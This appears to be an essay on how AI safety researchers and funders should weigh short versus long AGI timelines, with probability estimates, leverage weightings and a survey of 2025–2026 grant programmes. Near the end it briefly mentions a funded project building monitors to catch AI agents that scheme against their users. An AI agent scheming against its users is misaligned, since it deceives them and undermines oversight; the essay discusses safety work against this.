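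MacAskill and Taylor think people have neglected the other term, $W$. To estimate it, they each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Each guess is the probability of a condition given no takeover and the conditions above it in the table.

| Condition for a very good future | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
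| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| **Product** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Forethought summarises the difference as 30 to 50%. The 2045 timeline comes out worse than the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by then.

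The estimate is fragile. MacAskill and Taylor give extreme concentration of power as the main reason why short timelines are worse, but their figure for it changes less between 2027 and 2035 than the two figures for values and reflection, which are harder to estimate. They describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and write that on another day they could easily have rated the future highest on short timelines. They published the note as rough work to get feedback, and they consider the method more important than the numbers.

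Forethought's conclusions depend on who is acting. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline. They would have more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds this plausible for well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once. It is less likely for funders, because new projects need time to hire and train people, which would make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028. Funders have more leverage nearer 2035, when they may be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. People working to improve a future without a takeover should probably plan for timelines of more than ten years.

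The note doesn't discuss deep learning science, so applying its conclusions to the field takes some inference. Its three dates would find a ten-year project that starts now at very different stages:

- At the end of 2027, the project would have nine years of work left, and automated researchers would have little time to do it before AI became far more capable than people.
- At the end of 2035, it would have one year left, which AI researchers could complete even if they worked no faster than people.
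- At the end of 2045, the theory would have been ready for nine years, but other people's efforts would probably have left less risk for it to reduce.

The 2035 timeline is therefore best for the science, and MacAskill and Taylor also rate the future highest on it. But they deliberately leave probability out of the comparison. If someone thinks the 2027 timeline is five times as likely as the 2035 one, a future worth 50% more is not enough reason to plan for 2035.

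### The case for concentrating on short timelines

In a 2026 post for the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin argues for giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. Because the most important decisions about AI will be spread over the years before and after any milestone, he starts with rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for when people will make those decisions. He then triples the figure for the years before 2029 and divides the figure for the years after 2036 by three.

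| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

With these weights, the period with the most important decisions matters least. Levin, drawing on Greenblatt, gives two main reasons for them. If powerful AI comes later, many more people, including world leaders, will probably be working on the problem, and existing efforts will have had time to produce results. If it comes soon, people already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter, so they can choose their work more precisely.

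These figures are bad for slow research. A ten-year project that starts now could inform only the decisions after 2036, while a two-year project could inform all those from 2029 onwards. To break even, the slow project has to be worth 2.1 times as much as the fast one before weighting, and 4.4 times as much after weighting. To break even with a project that takes a few months and could inform nearly all the decisions, it has to be worth almost eight times as much.

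Levin says the weights could be totally wrong. He adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, the funder then called Open Philanthropy. With weights of 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 3 and 1/3, the years after 2036 would again matter most, and the slow project would need to be worth only 2.7 times as much as the two-year one.

Researchers can neglect kinds of work as well as timelines. Two leading interpretability teams have turned to work that gives quicker results, and Anthropic is moving staff into safety work. Urgent work may therefore be less neglected now than at the start of 2026, and basic science more neglected. This weakens the argument for moving theorists to urgent work, though it has no bearing on whether the theory will succeed.

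Urgent work is also more flexible. Forethought points out that people who prepare for short timelines build a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But it adds that postponing long-term work can have a downside. If researchers spend the next five years on urgent work and only then start on a theory that takes ten years to develop, they will finish in 2041, and hiring more people won't change the fact that some steps have to be done in order.

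### The same forecast, different choices

Two people who agree about timelines can still have good reasons to do different work. The slow and fast projects were both worth 1.0 on the early forecast, but that assumed the same person would be equally good at both. An engineer who already audits models at an AI company might produce 1.5 with fast work and 0.5 with theory, which would make fast work clearly better for them.

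A theorist who has spent ten years on the mathematics of wide networks might be only 40% as effective as a specialist at testing models. If theory finished in time is worth five times as much as the specialist's work, and unfinished theory is worth nothing, the theorist should switch to testing only if the chance of finishing in time is below 8%, since 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. Even then, the theorist may do better to stay in the field and work on the predictions people need before they can trust AIs with research tasks that people can't check. This work is urgent and still uses a theorist's skills.

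A new student has to decide whether to spend years learning before doing most of their work. Multiplier considers a master's degree in public policy that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective per year until the end of 2036. Before weighting for leverage, someone who skips the degree can influence 60% of the important decisions. Someone who takes it can influence 45%, which is equivalent to 63% after multiplying by 1.4 for their greater effectiveness. After weighting for leverage, the figures are 87% for skipping the degree and 61% for taking it. A doctorate in deep learning science takes longer, but the student does research along the way, so the early years aren't lost in the same way.

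Short timelines probably reduce the value of training new researchers more than they reduce the value of research, because an AI system can continue a half-finished proof but can't make use of a student's partial training. Training also has less time to become useful, since a new researcher's work loses much of its value once AI can do the same job, which may happen well before AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. For example, if AI can do most research in the field by 2030, a student who begins in 2027 and graduates in 2032 might still write early papers that guide the AI, but their work after graduating would be worth much less.

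On the other hand, Levin argues that if powerful AI doesn't arrive soon, a degree is useful for many kinds of work, whereas researchers planning for a distant future have to guess what AI will look like then. So training loses more of its value than research does if automation comes early, though research may lose more if automation comes late and in an unexpected form. The value of training also depends on what students learn, because someone trained mainly to run experiments is easier to replace than someone who can judge whether an AI-written theory is right.

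A funder with a ten-year budget can change course more easily than an individual researcher. If the funder spends the budget in ten equal yearly payments and sees after two years that powerful AI is close, it still has 80% of the money for urgent work, whereas a theorist can't recover the two years. The funder therefore risks less money on slow research than the full cost of a ten-year project suggests. But researchers who expect a funder to leave at any moment will choose shorter projects, so the funder may have to guarantee several years of support to get slow work done at all.

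### Why the field should do both

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends a portfolio in which different people prepare for different timelines. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure that every plausible timeline is covered. Individuals don't need to hedge, and would often do worse if they tried, since someone who splits a career between theory and testing may not become good at either. Ord also warns against avoiding long projects for fear of feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives first, since a project that fails for that reason can still have been the best choice at the time.

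For a field that wants to do as much good as possible on average, the main reason to divide its effort is that returns diminish. The first few people to work on a problem take the most promising ideas, and later ones add less. If returns didn't diminish, the field should put everyone on whichever kind of work had the higher expected value. Suppose instead that four times as many people achieve only twice as much. If a share $x$ of the field does slow research, the total value is

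$$S\sqrt{x} + F\sqrt{1-x}$$

where $S$ and $F$ are the expected values of slow and fast work. The total is highest when $x = S^2/(S^2 + F^2)$. The earlier examples then give the following shares:

| Example | Slow work ($S$) | Fast work ($F$) | Best share for slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late forecast | 3.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Early forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5% chance that slow work finishes in time, 40% for fast | 0.25 | 0.4 | 28% |
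| No chance that slow work finishes, retained share 0.07 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 11% |

The field should do some slow research even when it has no chance of finishing, provided that AI researchers could use the results. The exact shares depend on the assumption of square-root returns. If returns diminish more slowly than that, the better kind of work should get a larger share of the people. A tiny share might also be wasted. Theorists need colleagues who can check their proofs, so a very small group may be less productive per person than a slightly larger one.

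These shares are for the whole field, so someone joining it also needs to know how many people are already doing each kind of work. Nobody seems to have good figures. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests analysing how the safety community divides its effort between timelines. In his Forethought essay, Ord suspected that the community was betting on early AI, not just hedging against it, though he wasn't sure. Levin isn't sure either, but thinks the current division may not be far from what his weighted figures imply.

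### What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example of funding for slow research is the Simons Foundation's collaboration on the physics of learning, launched in August 2025. The foundation supports mathematics and basic science. The collaboration's 17 researchers, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford, treat AI as a complex physical system. Much of their work is on what Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics.

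The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, charities and AI companies. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards, chosen from more than 800 applications. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals in 2026 for research on the trustworthiness of the most advanced AI. One aim is to control what AI systems learn as well as what they say.

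| Programme | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation, physics of learning | Up to $2 million a year, shared by the group | 4 years, with a possible extension of 3 |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million in total, £50,000 to £1 million per project | 6 to 24 months recommended |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1 million per project, or $1 million to $5 million and more | 1 to 3 years |

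None of these programmes guarantees ten years of support. The Simons collaboration comes closest, and would last until about 2032 if fully extended. But its $2 million a year, including overheads, is only about $118,000 for each of its 17 members, and the programme isn't primarily about safety. Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025), a page by one of the participating groups, gives the aim as understanding and improving how large networks learn. The collaboration's members may therefore produce much of the theory without working on the parts that matter most for safety. A safety funder could add a lot by paying for those parts.

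One Alignment Project grant does roughly that. Ganguli and Eva Silverstein, both members of the Simons collaboration, are testing an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent. Its designers intend its solutions to follow a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict. The project will also test whether the method can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from the simpler, misaligned ones that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warned about.

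The Alignment Project's rules make it less suitable for building a field. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the selection board has no preference between immediate and long-term impact. But the money can't pay for training, and it can support doctoral students only while they work on the funded project, so it isn't meant to cover a whole four-year doctorate. Projects that AISI funds directly should last four to six months. A theorist can use such a grant for part of a longer programme, but has to find more money to continue.

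Smaller grants have also supported foundational work. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 to Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to alignment. That is a substantial sum for this field, since Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, which recommended the Timaeus grants, spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

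Other funding supports research that can be used sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million. One is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and another is using AI to detect disguised biological threats. Projects like these can produce usable tools without a theory of training.

Funding for the next steps is less certain. When UK AISI announced its awards in February, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A missed round may delay the start of a two-year project. A ten-year project funded by two-year grants needs at least five in a row. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a project that has its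 first grant has only a 41% chance of getting the other four without a gap.
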